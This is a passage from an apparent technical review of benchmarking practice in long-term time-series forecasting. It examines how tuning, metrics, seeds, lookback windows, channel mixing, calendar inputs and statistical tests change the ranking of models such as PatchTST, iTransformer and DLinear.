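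Oddly, DLinear's error falls by three-quarters when the forecast horizon doubles. The chosen settings may have suited the 336-step horizon badly, particularly if a single search chose the settings for all four horizons. If so, DLinear's rank depends on how well the tuning happened to work at that horizon, as well as on which horizons were chosen.

### MAE or MSE, mean seed or best seed

Average ranks limit the influence of any single extreme score, but they don't produce a stable winner here either. Brigato and colleagues calculated average ranks in four ways from the same runs. Five equally good models should each have an average rank of about 3.

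| Model | MAE, mean of seeds | MAE, best seed | MSE, mean of seeds | MSE, best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 3.07 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 3.14 | 3.07 | **2.93** | **2.71** |
| iTransformer | **2.86** | 3.07 | **2.93** | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 2.93 | **2.64** | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 3.00 | 2.93 | **2.93** | 3.00 |

iTransformer leads on mean MAE, TimeMixer on best-seed MAE and PatchTST on best-seed MSE, while mean MSE gives a three-way tie. PatchTST is last by the first of these measures and first by the last of them. An author who preferred any of these three models could choose a standard metric and a common way of reporting seeds that puts it in first place.

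The difference between the mean and the best seed is largest when a training run fails. On Exchange at the 336-step horizon, TimeMixer's best run has an MSE of 1.58, but the mean of its three runs is 134,815. Using the mean instead of the best run raises its average MSE over all 14 datasets from 0.76 to 2,408 but hardly worsens its average rank. PatchTST had a milder failure on the Beijing air data, where it ranks second by best seed and last by mean.

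Reporting only the seed with the lowest test error hides such failures and favors models whose runs vary a lot. The median of the three runs would avoid both problems as long as only one run failed.

A chart's scale can also distort how large the differences between scores look. Brigato and colleagues drew the same scores as radar charts on two kinds of scale. On absolute scales, some trivial differences looked large, and the real differences on MotorImagery and BenzeneConcentration were hard to see.

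### A test for any difference at all

Brigato and colleagues built a model called iPatch to show how easily a new model can appear to be the best. iPatch divides each channel's lookback window into cycles, such as days. It applies attention first between channels, as iTransformer does, and then between the cycles of each channel, much as PatchTST does with its patches.

On the 14 datasets, iPatch had the best average rank of six models (3.07) and the second-lowest averaged MSE and MAE. Many papers have introduced a model with results of this kind. Brigato and colleagues then applied the Friedman test, which asks whether the models' average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. With N datasets, k models and an average rank of R for each model, the statistic is:

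χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [Σ R² − k(k + 1)² / 4]

The sum runs over the models. If all models are equally good, every average rank should be near (k + 1)/2 and the bracket should be close to zero. For 14 datasets and six models, the factor in front is 4 and the bracket is 0.286, which gives a statistic of 1.14. The statistic would average about 5 if the six models were equally good, and it must exceed 11.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.95, so chance alone would produce rank differences at least this large 95% of the time.

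The ranks therefore contain no evidence of an overall winner, but the six models may not be equally good, because a test on 14 datasets can miss real differences. If one model had an average rank of 2.0 and the other five each averaged 3.8, most readers would call that model the winner, yet the statistic would be 10.8, just short of significance. Like any method based on ranks, the test also ignores the size of iTransformer's lead on MotorImagery.

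Adding iPatch also changed the order of the older models. When five models were ranked by mean MSE, iTransformer tied for first, with an average rank of 2.93. When iPatch was added as the sixth, iTransformer tied with DLinear for last, at 3.71. It fell because iPatch had a lower error on 11 datasets, which moved iTransformer down one rank on each.

### Does iPatch beat iTransformer?

Brigato and colleagues next compared the models in pairs with the sign test. If two models are equally good, each should win on about half of the 14 datasets. The six models form 15 pairs, and in 14 of these the wins split 7 to 7 or 8 to 6. DLinear, the oldest and simplest of the models, tied with both TimeXer and iPatch. In the remaining pair, iPatch beat iTransformer 11 to 3. Brigato and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 and conclude that iPatch is significantly better. They offer this as an example of a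 claim that an author can support without naming a best model overall.

The claim is weaker than they suggest. The exact probability that 14 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3, in either direction, is:

2 · (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.057

The four numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get 11, 12, 13 and 14 heads. The resulting p-value is just above the 5% threshold. A one-sided test of whether iPatch is better would give 0.029, but Brigato and colleagues describe their test as looking for a difference in either direction.

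They also tested 15 pairs, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) stresses that pairwise comparisons need a correction for this, whichever test is used. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033, so iPatch would have needed 13 wins out of 14. If the 15 comparisons were independent and all the models equally good, there would be a 59% chance of at least one split of 11 to 3 or more lopsided. The pairs share models, so that figure is only a rough guide.

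The evidence that iPatch beats iTransformer is weak even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is arguably unnecessary, because Brigato and colleagues designed iPatch as an upgrade of iTransformer. This was the natural pair to test, and a researcher who had announced that single test in advance would not have to correct for the other 14. But iPatch won by 0.001 or less on ETTh2, TDBrain and AustraliaRainfall. If one of those wins had been a loss, the split would have been 10 to 4 and the p-value 0.18. The 11 wins are also less independent than the test assumes, since four of them come from the ETT datasets, which record only two electricity transformers.

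iTransformer still has the lower average MSE, at 0.570 against 0.604, but more than 90% of that gap again comes from MotorImagery. A user with typical datasets might reasonably try iPatch first, while someone with brain recordings would have good reason to choose iTransformer.

### Setup or chance

When dropping a dataset or a horizon, or switching from MSE to MAE, changes the winner, the networks and their forecasts stay the same, so random variation in training can't cause the reversal. It could still affect which model leads under a given setup, and a new round of tuning might produce a different set of winners.

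Brigato and colleagues checked this by repeating the whole procedure for four of the models (all but TimeMixer) on ten datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they ran two independent searches and trained three final networks after each, all at the 96-step horizon. The two searches led to nearly the same scores, though PatchTST on the Beijing air data and TimeXer on BenzeneConcentration varied somewhat. The agreement was closer when they compared only the best of the three runs. This is good evidence that most of the reversals in their study come from setup choices rather than luck in the search.

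The check is less informative about models with the closest scores. It shows agreement on a scale from 0 to about 2.5, where a gap of 0.005 is invisible. TimeXer and PatchTST are far closer than that on the six datasets in the horizon comparison above. The check also leaves out the longer horizons, where DLinear had its strange result on Exchange, and TimeMixer, which had the worst failed run.

A later study, *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (2026), guards more carefully against luck in tuning. It compares models that adapt their patch boundaries to the data with versions of the same models that use uniform patches. The experimenters trained every candidate setting with three seeds and selected by mean validation error, so they were less likely to choose a poor setting because of a single lucky run. They then trained the selected settings with five new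 seeds. The experiments covered eight datasets and four horizons, and took 4,800 tuning runs and 960 final runs.

The adaptive versions had a larger search budget than the uniform ones, with more candidate settings to choose from. This is a strength in a sceptical study, because a disappointing result for adaptive patching is harder to blame on poor tuning. It would be a flaw in a study meant to prove that adaptive patching works, because the larger search could explain a win.

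Studies that tune every model over the same hyperparameter ranges can still disagree about which model is best. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) also used one set of ranges for all its models, with up to ten layers and learning rates as low as 0.0000001, and found PatchTST ahead.

### The objections

Brigato and colleagues anticipate the objection that their own results might be suboptimal. They reply that this would only confirm their point, since it would mean that small changes in the experiment shift the ranking. This reply is weak because a better search might instead reveal a clear and lasting winner. The comparison with the original papers is more persuasive, since the retuned scores on ETT and Weather are about as good as the published ones or better. The main exception is TimeMixer on ETT (0.349 retuned, 0.333 published).

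Brigato and colleagues chose five recent models to examine the latest claims of progress. Critics could also object that these models do not represent the field, but the three models added in the journal version weaken this objection.

The strongest objection is that some models may be consistently best on particular kinds of data. Brigato and colleagues answer that success in a narrow setting does not make a model universally superior. That is true, but a forecaster with one kind of data doesn't need a universal winner. In their own results, the same model has the lowest mean MSE at every horizon on four of the 14 datasets: DLinear on ETTm2 and AustraliaRainfall, TimeXer on TDBrain, and iTransformer on MotorImagery. DLinear's leads are small, at about 3% on ETTm2 and 1% on AustraliaRainfall, but iTransformer's average error on MotorImagery is less than half that of the next model.

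Such local winners would be most useful if one could predict them from the data. Common advice is to use models that mix channels when the channels move together. Brigato and colleagues tested this by comparing iTransformer, which mixes channels, with PatchTST, which does not. They measured how closely channels move together by the share of their total variance that a single common pattern explains. Neither model did increasingly well as that share rose. iTransformer had its greatest success on MotorImagery, which has the lowest share of all 14 datasets, at 31%.

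They also questioned the advice from two earlier benchmark studies, BasicTS+ and TFB, to use linear models on series without clear patterns and transformers on series with them. At the 96-step horizon, PatchTST had a lower error than DLinear both on pedestrian counts, which have a strong daily cycle, and on exchange rates, which do not. But on exchange rates the errors were close, at 0.095 for PatchTST and 0.096 for DLinear, and at 720 steps DLinear's error was little more than a third of PatchTST's.

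## Experiments that change one choice at a time

Brigato and colleagues varied the lookback window, learning rate and network size together, so their results can't show which one changed a model's ranking. Separating the effects requires changing one choice while holding the others fixed. In experiments that do this, choices that get little mention in papers, such as the window or the use of calendar data, often matter more than the components a model is named after.

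### The lookback window

Many papers give every model a lookback window of 96 steps. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues let each model choose among 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps. For each model, dataset and horizon, they ran 20 trials of an automatic search, kept the setting with the lowest validation MSE and averaged the results over five seeds. They tested ten variants of six models: DLinear, iTransformer, and both channel-independent and channel-dependent versions of PatchTST, TimeMixer, TSMixer (a stack of plain fully connected layers) and Crossformer (a transformer with attention along time and between channels).

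The best window length differed between the two kinds of model. Channel-independent models did best with 96 steps in only 11% of cases, while channel-dependent models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55%.

A window of 96 hourly steps covers four days, so a channel-independent model that sees Tuesday to Friday of the electricity data must forecast the weekend without a weekend in its input. A window of 336 steps contains two full weeks. A channel-dependent model can make up for some of the missing history with readings from other channels. Lengthening the window also increases its risk of overfitting more, because each extra step on the Electricity dataset adds 321 inputs, any of which may correlate with the target by chance. A fixed window of 96 steps therefore puts channel-independent models in particular at a disadvantage.

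The best window length also depends on the recording interval. Windows of around 96 steps worked best on the hourly ETT datasets, and windows of more than 336 steps worked best on the quarter-hourly ones. Both cover roughly the same stretch of time.

Changing the window can reverse the ranking of two models. On Weather at the 96-step horizon, the channel-dependent version of Crossformer beat that of TimeMixer with a window of 96 but lost to it with a window of 336. Abdelmalak and colleagues retuned all the other settings for each window, so the reversal doesn't come from settings that suited only one window.

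A study with a fixed window gives an idea of how much that choice can affect results. In *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also allowed 20 trials per model but kept the window at 96. On Electricity at the 96-step horizon, Crossformer had an MSE of 0.135 and PatchTST 0.174. Abdelmalak and colleagues, who let the window vary, list PatchTST at 0.129 and Crossformer at 0.150, or 0.139 without channel mixing. PatchTST's error is about a quarter lower in their study, which puts it ahead of Crossformer.

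The window probably explains most of this, but the two studies also used different code and search ranges. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Electricity, 35% of Crossformer trials, 40% of PatchTST trials and 85% of TimeMixer trials crashed because the graphics card ran out of memory. TimeMixer was left with only three working trials out of 20, so the seemingly equal search budgets were very unequal in practice.

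### PatchTST's lead on the standard datasets

With tuned windows, the channel-independent PatchTST had the best average rank of the ten variants on seven standard datasets, at 2.14. The channel-independent TSMixer followed at 2.71, and no other variant did better than 5.00. Four models had two versions, and the channel-independent version won 21 of the 28 comparisons. Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that PatchTST remains the state of the art, which seems to contradict Brigato and colleagues' finding that there is no champion.

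PatchTST's lead is weaker than it looks. It came first on ETTh1, Electricity and Traffic, but its margin over DLinear on ETTh1 was only 0.001. Its Electricity and Traffic scores did not come from the shared search, since an asterisk marks them as taken from the paper that introduced TimeMixer. The four Traffic scores are also identical to those listed for TimeMixer, which suggests a copying error. On the five remaining datasets, PatchTST and TSMixer tie with an average rank of 2.6.

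Some of the published averages don't match the detailed scores either. iTransformer's published average on Electricity, for example, is 0.220, but its scores at the four horizons average 0.164, which would move it from ninth place to fourth. Recalculating all the averages for the five datasets from the detailed scores puts TSMixer first with an average rank of 2.5, followed by the channel-independent TimeMixer (2.8) and PatchTST (2.9).

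The result is therefore compatible with Brigato and colleagues' conclusion. PatchTST also had the best average rank in their comparison when they used each model's best seed, and it is a sensible first choice for these datasets if the window can be chosen freely. But neither study shows that it reliably beats the next-best model. The stronger finding, that the channel-independent versions did better as a group, concerns a design choice rather than a single model.

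### Chaotic systems, where mixing channels helps

Abdelmalak and colleagues suspected that channel mixing fails on the standard datasets because the channels there have little to tell about each other. To check this, they used a Granger test, which asks whether the past of one channel helps to predict another. It compares two linear regressions for a channel, one on its own last L values and one that adds the last L values of a second channel. With SSR₁ and SSR₂ for their summed squared errors, N for the number of observations and k for the number of coefficients in the larger regression, the statistic is:

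F = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂) / L] / [SSR₂ / (N − k)]

If the second channel is useless, F should be about 1. On the standard datasets, F averaged 2.46 with 30 past steps and 1.23 with 192, so other channels add little when a channel's own history is long. This fits the finding that channel-independent models do better with long windows.

The test also helps to explain why Brigato and colleagues found no link between channel mixing and the variance that channels share. Two channels that rise and fall together share a lot of variance, but neither helps to forecast the other. The test is rough, though, because it covers only linear effects between pairs of channels and uses only the first 1,000 steps of each dataset, which on Weather is less than a week.

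To get data with strong links between variables, Abdelmalak and colleagues simulated six chaotic systems, including a double pendulum and the Lorenz equations, a simple model of atmospheric convection. In these systems, the equations for one variable contain the others, and small differences in the starting state grow quickly. The F statistic averaged 335 with 30 past steps and 35 with 192.

Here the channel-dependent versions won 18 of 24 comparisons. The channel-dependent Crossformer had the lowest error on four of the six systems and an average rank of 1.50, while PatchTST's average rank fell to 5.17. DLinear, which had come second on ETTh1, was last on five systems, and its error was 45% to 118% higher than Crossformer's.

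Channel mixing accounts for only a small part of these gaps, so most of Crossformer's advantage must come from other parts of its design. The channel-independent Crossformer ranked second overall (2.50), ahead of every channel-dependent version of the other models. Its MSE on the Lorenz system was 0.667, compared with 0.643 with mixing, 0.839 for PatchTST and 0.934 for DLinear. PatchTST did better without mixing on four of the six systems.

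Abdelmalak and colleagues also chose these systems because their variables depend on each other, so the experiment shows that such data can reverse the ranking, but not how common such datasets are. They ran the Granger test on 40 datasets from the Monash archive, a large public collection, and only six had an F statistic above 10.

### Shared or separate parameters

Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) examine several design choices in turn in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*. Their position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference builds on a December 2025 paper. They argue that comparing whole models can't show which part of a model produced a gain, even if everyone tunes fairly. Their experiments use Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar (output from 137 solar plants), mostly at the 96-step horizon and with three seeds.

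They begin with the question of which parameters the series have in common. Let xⁱ be the past of series i. A model can forecast it in three ways:

- global: F(xⁱ; θ), with the same parameters θ for every series
- local: F(xⁱ; θⁱ), with separate parameters for each series
- hybrid: F(xⁱ; θ, φⁱ), with shared parameters θ and a few extra ones, φⁱ, for each series

Published models differ on this point, and sometimes only the code reveals which kind they are. TimeMixer, for example, learns separate parameters for each series in its normalisation step, which makes it a hybrid, whereas iTransformer is global. Moretti and colleagues ran four models in both forms, with the same hyperparameters on both sides:

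| Model | Electricity, global | Electricity, hybrid | Traffic, global | Traffic, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.180 | **0.151** | **0.463** | 0.464 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | **0.139** | **0.409** | 0.435 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 | **0.141** | **0.512** | 0.540 |
| Plain transformer | 0.151 | **0.136** | **0.392** | 0.417 |

In their original forms, TimeMixer has a lower error than iTransformer on Electricity (0.151 against 0.154). But iTransformer has the lower error when both models are global (0.154 against 0.180) and when both are hybrid (0.139 against 0.151). The ranking reverses in the same way on Weather. Anyone who tested the two models as published would credit TimeMixer's multi-scale design with a win that depends on a few extra parameters per series.

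These extra parameters help when the series behave differently from each other, as in Electricity, where customers have their own habits, and Weather, where the channels measure different physical quantities. In Traffic, where all the sensors measure the same thing, the parameters made almost no difference or made forecasts worse, perhaps because they fitted noise.

The same contrast is clearer in linear regression because the model has few other components. Using separate weights for each channel lowered the MSE from 0.174 to 0.144 on Weather but raised it from 0.410 to 0.426 on Traffic.

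### Calendar inputs

The timestamps of a series give the hour and weekday of every step a model has to forecast. iTransformer's original code uses this information, but the original versions of PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer do not. Moretti and colleagues added calendar inputs to these three models and removed them from iTransformer and a plain transformer.

On Solar, iTransformer's lead over PatchTST came almost entirely from calendar inputs. iTransformer with calendar inputs had an MSE of 0.197, and PatchTST without them had 0.225. When both models had calendar inputs, the scores were 0.197 and 0.196, and when neither did, they were 0.221 and 0.225. It makes sense that calendar inputs help with solar power in particular, because the 96 ten-minute steps given to the model cover only 16 hours, less than a full day.

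Across all five models and four datasets, the effect of calendar inputs ranged from a 14% reduction in error to a 2% increase. Crossformer hardly benefited on any dataset. Some of the comparisons between models need caution. The stated window is 96 steps, but PatchTST without calendar inputs has an MSE of 0.134 on Electricity, far below the 0.174 that Xu and colleagues found with that window. A longer window for PatchTST would explain the difference. The comparison of PatchTST with and without calendar inputs would still be valid, as long as both runs used the same window.

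### Plain networks and a missing component

Moretti and colleagues then gave standard networks the same advantages as the published models, including per-series parameters and calendar inputs. With a window of 336 steps (96 on Solar), the MSEs at the 96-step horizon were:

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fully connected network | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | **0.194** |
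| Plain transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |
| Linear regression, separate weights | 0.134 | **0.144** | 0.426 | 0.223 |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| PatchTST | **0.125** | 0.148 | **0.345** | 0.197 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |

The plain networks perform about as well as TimeMixer, one of the more elaborate recent designs, and Moretti and colleagues conclude that simple models can match the state of the art. That holds for three of the datasets, but on Traffic, PatchTST's error is about 5% lower than the plain transformer's, and the scores vary by only about 0.003 between seeds. Patches, or some other part of PatchTST, seem to help there.

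Linear regression's first place on Weather also depends on the metric. It ranks eighth by MAE among the ten models in the full comparison, which is less surprising given that it minimises squared errors.

The last experiment replaced iTransformer's best-known component, attention between channels, with a simple feedforward layer. The MSE went from 0.148 to 0.149 on Electricity, stayed at 0.171 on Weather, and fell from 0.393 to 0.390 on Traffic and from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar. On these datasets, attention between channels contributed little or nothing, or made the forecasts worse. It may still matter on other datasets. Brigato and colleagues found a large lead for iTransformer on the MotorImagery brain recordings, and repeating the experiment there would show whether attention was the reason.

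### A model card, and two objections

To make such differences visible, Moretti and colleagues propose a "forecasting model card", a short form that authors would publish with each model. It asks for:

- the window length, how the model treats missing values, and whether it can forecast series it has never seen
- whether the model is global, local or hybrid, and which parameters the series share
- scaling, calendar data and other additional inputs
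- the components that process time, and their computing cost as the series get longer
- the components that link series, and their cost as the number of series grows

The card would have made the mismatch between TimeMixer and iTransformer easy to see, but it wouldn't show unequal tuning because it has no field for the search budget.

Moretti and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. The first is that better datasets and fair tuning would be enough. They agree that both are necessary, but answer that fair tuning doesn't help if one model receives calendar information and another doesn't. The second is that benchmarks of whole models have driven progress before, as ImageNet did in image recognition. They accept that this can work, and note that competitions between complete forecasting methods helped establish the value of sharing parameters across series. But they think such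 comparisons are brittle and teach researchers little about the causes of a result.

Changing one choice at a time matters more to a researcher who wants to build on the winning model, because they need to know which part to keep. A power company that only wants the lowest error can choose a complete model without knowing why it works.

Changing one choice at a time has its own weakness, because choices can interact. Moretti and colleagues kept hyperparameters fixed when they added per-series parameters or calendar inputs, and the enlarged model might have done better with a different learning rate. In Abdelmalak and colleagues' results, the value of channel mixing clearly depends on the length of the window, so an experiment with the window fixed at 96 would give a different answer from one with the window fixed at 512.

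Other researchers have tried to cover more combinations by breaking models into interchangeable parts. *CombinationTS* (2026) does this with windows of 96 to 512 steps and the same search space for all methods. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) uses a benchmark of components to assemble forecasters for new datasets. It limits the search to fully connected networks, on the grounds that this saves computing time without making the forecasts less accurate. If that is right, the choice between attention and simpler layers matters less than the other design choices, which agrees with Moretti and colleagues' results.

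### Test windows that disappear

A common option called "drop last" can change test scores even when the model stays the same. It discards the last batch of windows if that batch is incomplete, as it usually is. This does little harm in training, where the code shuffles the windows before each pass and so leaves out different ones each time. In testing the order is fixed, so the code always discards the latest windows, and how many it discards depends on the batch size.

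ETTh1 has 2,785 test windows at the 96-step horizon if the first inputs can reach back into the validation months. With batches of 32, the code fills 87 batches and discards the one window left over, but with batches of 256 it fills ten and discards 225, or 8% of the test data. If the forecasts in those 225 windows have errors 50% larger than the rest, leaving them out makes the score look about 4% better, which is more than the gap between many leading models.

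The creators of the TFB benchmark pointed out this fault. Abdelmalak and colleagues switched the option off during testing but did not measure how much it would have changed their scores. The danger is greatest when models use different batch sizes or authors copy scores from older papers. If all models use the same batch size, as in *CombinationTS*, they at least lose the same windows. Xu and colleagues tuned the batch size between 4 and 256. With the fault present, a search like theirs would test its models on slightly different data.

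### The length of the training history

The amount of past data used for training can also change how models rank. This is separate from the lookback window, since a model can train on ten years of data and still use only 96 steps as input for each forecast. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, study the amount of training data for financial returns, where old patterns fade quickly.

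A longer history reduces estimation noise but brings in more outdated data. A flexible model typically suffers more from both problems, while having some advantage that doesn't depend on the history, because it can represent more complicated patterns. If h is the number of past observations used for training, then in a simple version of their theory the extra cost of flexibility is:

φ(h) = ΔV/h + ΔW · h²

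ΔV is the flexible model's additional sensitivity to noise, and ΔW is its additional sensitivity to outdated data. The flexible model wins only where its fixed advantage exceeds φ(h). If ΔV = 2 and ΔW = 0.000001, φ(h) is 0.0425 for h = 50 observations, 0.03 for 100 and 0.05 for 200. A flexible model with a fixed advantage of 0.04 would therefore win with 100 observations but lose with 50 or 200.

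Song and Ding compared 14 linear, tree-based and neural models on large sets of financial data and found that the length of the history alone could reverse rankings. They trace the losses of flexible models mainly to forecasts that are too large. Their measure of accuracy is R², the proportion by which a forecast reduces the squared error of always predicting zero. For forecasts averaged over several runs, it equals:

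R² = 2ag − g²

Here a is the cosine similarity between forecasts and outcomes, and g is the size of the forecasts relative to the outcomes. Financial signals are weak, so a is small. With a = 0.1, R² is highest at g = 0.1, where it equals 0.01. A model with the same a but forecasts three times as large has an R² of −0.03, which is worse than always predicting zero.

Electricity use and road traffic are far more regular than share prices, so the effect is probably smaller on the standard datasets. But a ranking on ETTh1 is still a ranking of models trained on 12 months of data, and the order could change with three months or five years.

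### Linear models with careful tuning

Brigato and colleagues showed by retuning DLinear that a linear model can gain a lot from better hyperparameters, and its training method also matters. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that several popular linear forecasters are equivalent to ordinary linear regression, sometimes with a few added inputs. Researchers usually train these models step by step, like neural networks, although a formula gives the exact solution. The exact solutions forecast better than the trained versions in 72% of test settings. Since the models can represent the same forecasts, differences between them in a results table come from training, not design.

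Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, took this further with a method called SearchCast. It uses ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps the weights small. With X for the lookback windows, Y for the values to forecast and λ for the strength of the restraint, the weights are:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

The formula has a single solution, so the result does not depend on the random seed. Huang and colleagues focused on tuning the lookback window, λ, the normalisation of each window, and the use of artificially varied training data. The tuned models beat earlier linear forecasters on most combinations of dataset and horizon, and beat transformers and other neural networks on six of eight standard datasets.

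The best window length does not always increase with the forecast horizon, although researchers often assume it does. Huang and colleagues fitted a power law to the relationship and found exponents from +0.46 on ETTm2 to −0.19 on Exchange and Traffic. These exponents mean that when the horizon grows from 96 to 720 steps, the best window becomes about 2.5 times as long on ETTm2 but shrinks by about a third on Exchange and Traffic. Series within one dataset often needed different settings. Normalising by the most recent part of the window almost always worked better than normalising by the whole window.

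These wins show how easy DLinear can be to beat when a paper runs it with default settings as its simple baseline. They don't establish that linear models are better than neural networks, because a network with its own window and normalisation for each dataset might improve just as much. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* similarly reports that an ordinary linear regression, once tuned, outperformed both iTransformer and Chronos Base, a widely used foundation model.

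### ReNF and the gap between validation and test

Lu, Meng and Chen (2025), in *ReNF*, applied the same approach to a simple neural network of linear and fully connected layers. ReNF produces several forecasts of increasing length. With six blocks and a 720-step horizon, the first block forecasts 120 steps. The second block receives the original input and that forecast, then predicts all of the first 240 steps, and so on up to 720.

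ReNF had the lowest average MSE over four horizons on seven of eight datasets, beating the best rival by about 2% to 5%. On Traffic, its MSE was 0.365, compared with 0.357 for TimeBridge, a transformer that needs much more computation.

Unequal tuning favours ReNF in this comparison. Lu and colleagues tuned its learning rate, depth and one other setting, but ran the other models with their official configurations, changing only the lookback window. They also used a single seed. On Electricity, they list PatchTST at 0.171, while all five models retuned by Brigato and colleagues scored between 0.159 and 0.165. If better tuning brought PatchTST into that range, ReNF's lead over it would shrink by between a quarter and a half. ReNF would still be clearly ahead at 0.145, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

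Researchers normally use validation error to decide when to stop training, and keep the version of the network where it is lowest. Lu and colleagues' more general finding is that on smaller datasets this can select a version that is not the best on the test data. They recorded validation and test error during training and found that one could fall while the other rose. Models of different complexity learn at different speeds, so a misleading validation error can hurt one more than another and distort their ranking.

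Their remedy is to evaluate a running average of the network's weights. After every training step, they update the averaged weights θ′ from the current weights θ:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

With α between 0.99 and 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 100 to 1,000 steps. This smooths sudden jumps, and the validation and test errors follow each other more closely. The averaging itself doesn't use the test months, so other researchers could adopt it and still test fairly. Lu and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why it improves fully connected networks so much, and they have not shown that it would help ReNF's rivals equally.

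They also tested the number of successive forecasts. At the 720-step horizon, going from one forecast to six lowered the MSE from 0.311 to 0.307 on Weather, from 0.411 to 0.401 on ETTm1 and from 0.426 to 0.402 on Traffic. Each additional forecast also makes the network deeper, but an equally deep network with only one forecast did not show the same improvement.

Lu and colleagues also report that using the true values to pick the best of ReNF's forecasts at every time step would lower the MSE on ETTh1 from 0.391 to 0.270. They take this as a sign that better ways of combining forecasts probably exist. But picking this way lowers the error even when the forecasts differ only by random noise, so the drop is little evidence of what a real forecaster could achieve.

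The table below sets the size of each effect beside its consequence for the order of the models. Percentages refer to MSE.

| Choice | Size of effect | Did the order change? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback window (Abdelmalak and colleagues, Xu and colleagues) | PatchTST's error on Electricity about 26% lower with a free window, comparing two studies | Yes: PatchTST moved ahead of Crossformer |
| Channel mixing (Abdelmalak and colleagues) | Won 7 of 28 comparisons on standard datasets, 18 of 24 on chaotic systems | Yes, depending on the data |
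| Per-series parameters (Moretti and colleagues) | From 16% lower to 7% higher | Yes: TimeMixer and iTransformer swapped places |
| Calendar inputs (Moretti and colleagues) | From 14% lower to 2% higher | iTransformer's lead over PatchTST on Solar vanished |
| Removing attention between channels (Moretti and colleagues) | From 7% lower to 1% higher | iTransformer gained one place on Solar |
| Dropping the last test batch | Up to 8% of ETTh1's test windows lost with batches of 256 | Not measured |
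| Length of training history (Song and Ding) | Varies with the model and the data | Yes, on financial data |
| Exact solution for linear models (Toner and Darlow) | Better in 72% of test settings | Yes, among equivalent linear models |
| Six successive forecasts instead of one (Lu and colleagues) | 1% to 6% lower at 720 steps | Not tested against other models |

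## What audits of published papers show

Controlled experiments show how windows, settings and calendar inputs can change a ranking. To find out how often such choices affected published rankings, researchers have to check the papers and sometimes their code.

### Reported win rates

In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) counted how often each of the five models they studied had the lowest error in the paper that introduced it. They counted each combination of dataset and horizon separately.

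| Model | Wins by MSE | Wins by MAE |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 59.4% |
| TimeMixer, shared settings | 93.8% | 100% |
| TimeMixer, tuned | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| iTransformer | 33.3% | 47.2% |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | 60.7% |

These figures cannot all describe one lasting order, but they could describe steady progress, in which each model led until the next one arrived, because each paper compared its model mostly with older ones. Steady progress would also put the newest model well ahead when all five are retuned, but Brigato and colleagues retuned them and found no such lead. Going by each model's best run, TimeXer, one of the newest, had the lowest MSE on only two of 14 datasets, and each of the five came first at least once on the seven standard datasets.

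A win rate can also depend on what counts as a case. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a language model to forecasting, reports the best result in 36 of 40 cases. But the bottom row of its results table lists 36 first places for Time-LLM, 17 for PatchTST and one for DLinear. That is 54 first places in 40 cases, so some cases must have had two winners, perhaps one by MSE and another by MAE.

Even an undisputed win rate does not show which part of a model produced the wins. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three language-model-based forecasters, or replaced it with a single attention layer, and accuracy did not fall. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) describe this result in their survey of small forecasting models, *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*

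Win rates also leave out the size of the margin. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto show a typical results table with three unnamed methods from 2025. On ETTm1 at the 96-step horizon, the MSEs are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. One method has the lowest MSE at all four ETTm1 horizons and another has the lowest MAE at all four, so either could be reported as the best at every horizon, depending on the metric.

### Four ETT datasets counted as one

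iTransformer's win rate in its own paper depends on how the results are grouped. Across individual cases, it had the lowest MSE 33.3% of the time and the lowest MAE 47.2% of the time. After the iTransformer paper averaged the four ETT datasets into one, those shares rose to 71.4% and 85.7%. The MSE shares are consistent with 12 wins in 36 cases and five wins in seven.

Brigato and colleagues attribute the rise to the merging of the ETT datasets, but the higher figures also average over the four horizons. Before merging, they count iTransformer as the top model on five of nine datasets, or 56%, so merging ETT probably accounts for less than half of the rise.

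There is a good case for merging the four ETT datasets into one, since they record only two electricity transformers. But not all papers do this, and the choice helps some models more than others. TimeXer won on six of seven datasets, four of which were ETT. If the ETT datasets were merged, as in iTransformer, it would have won on three or four out of four.

### One baseline, two scores

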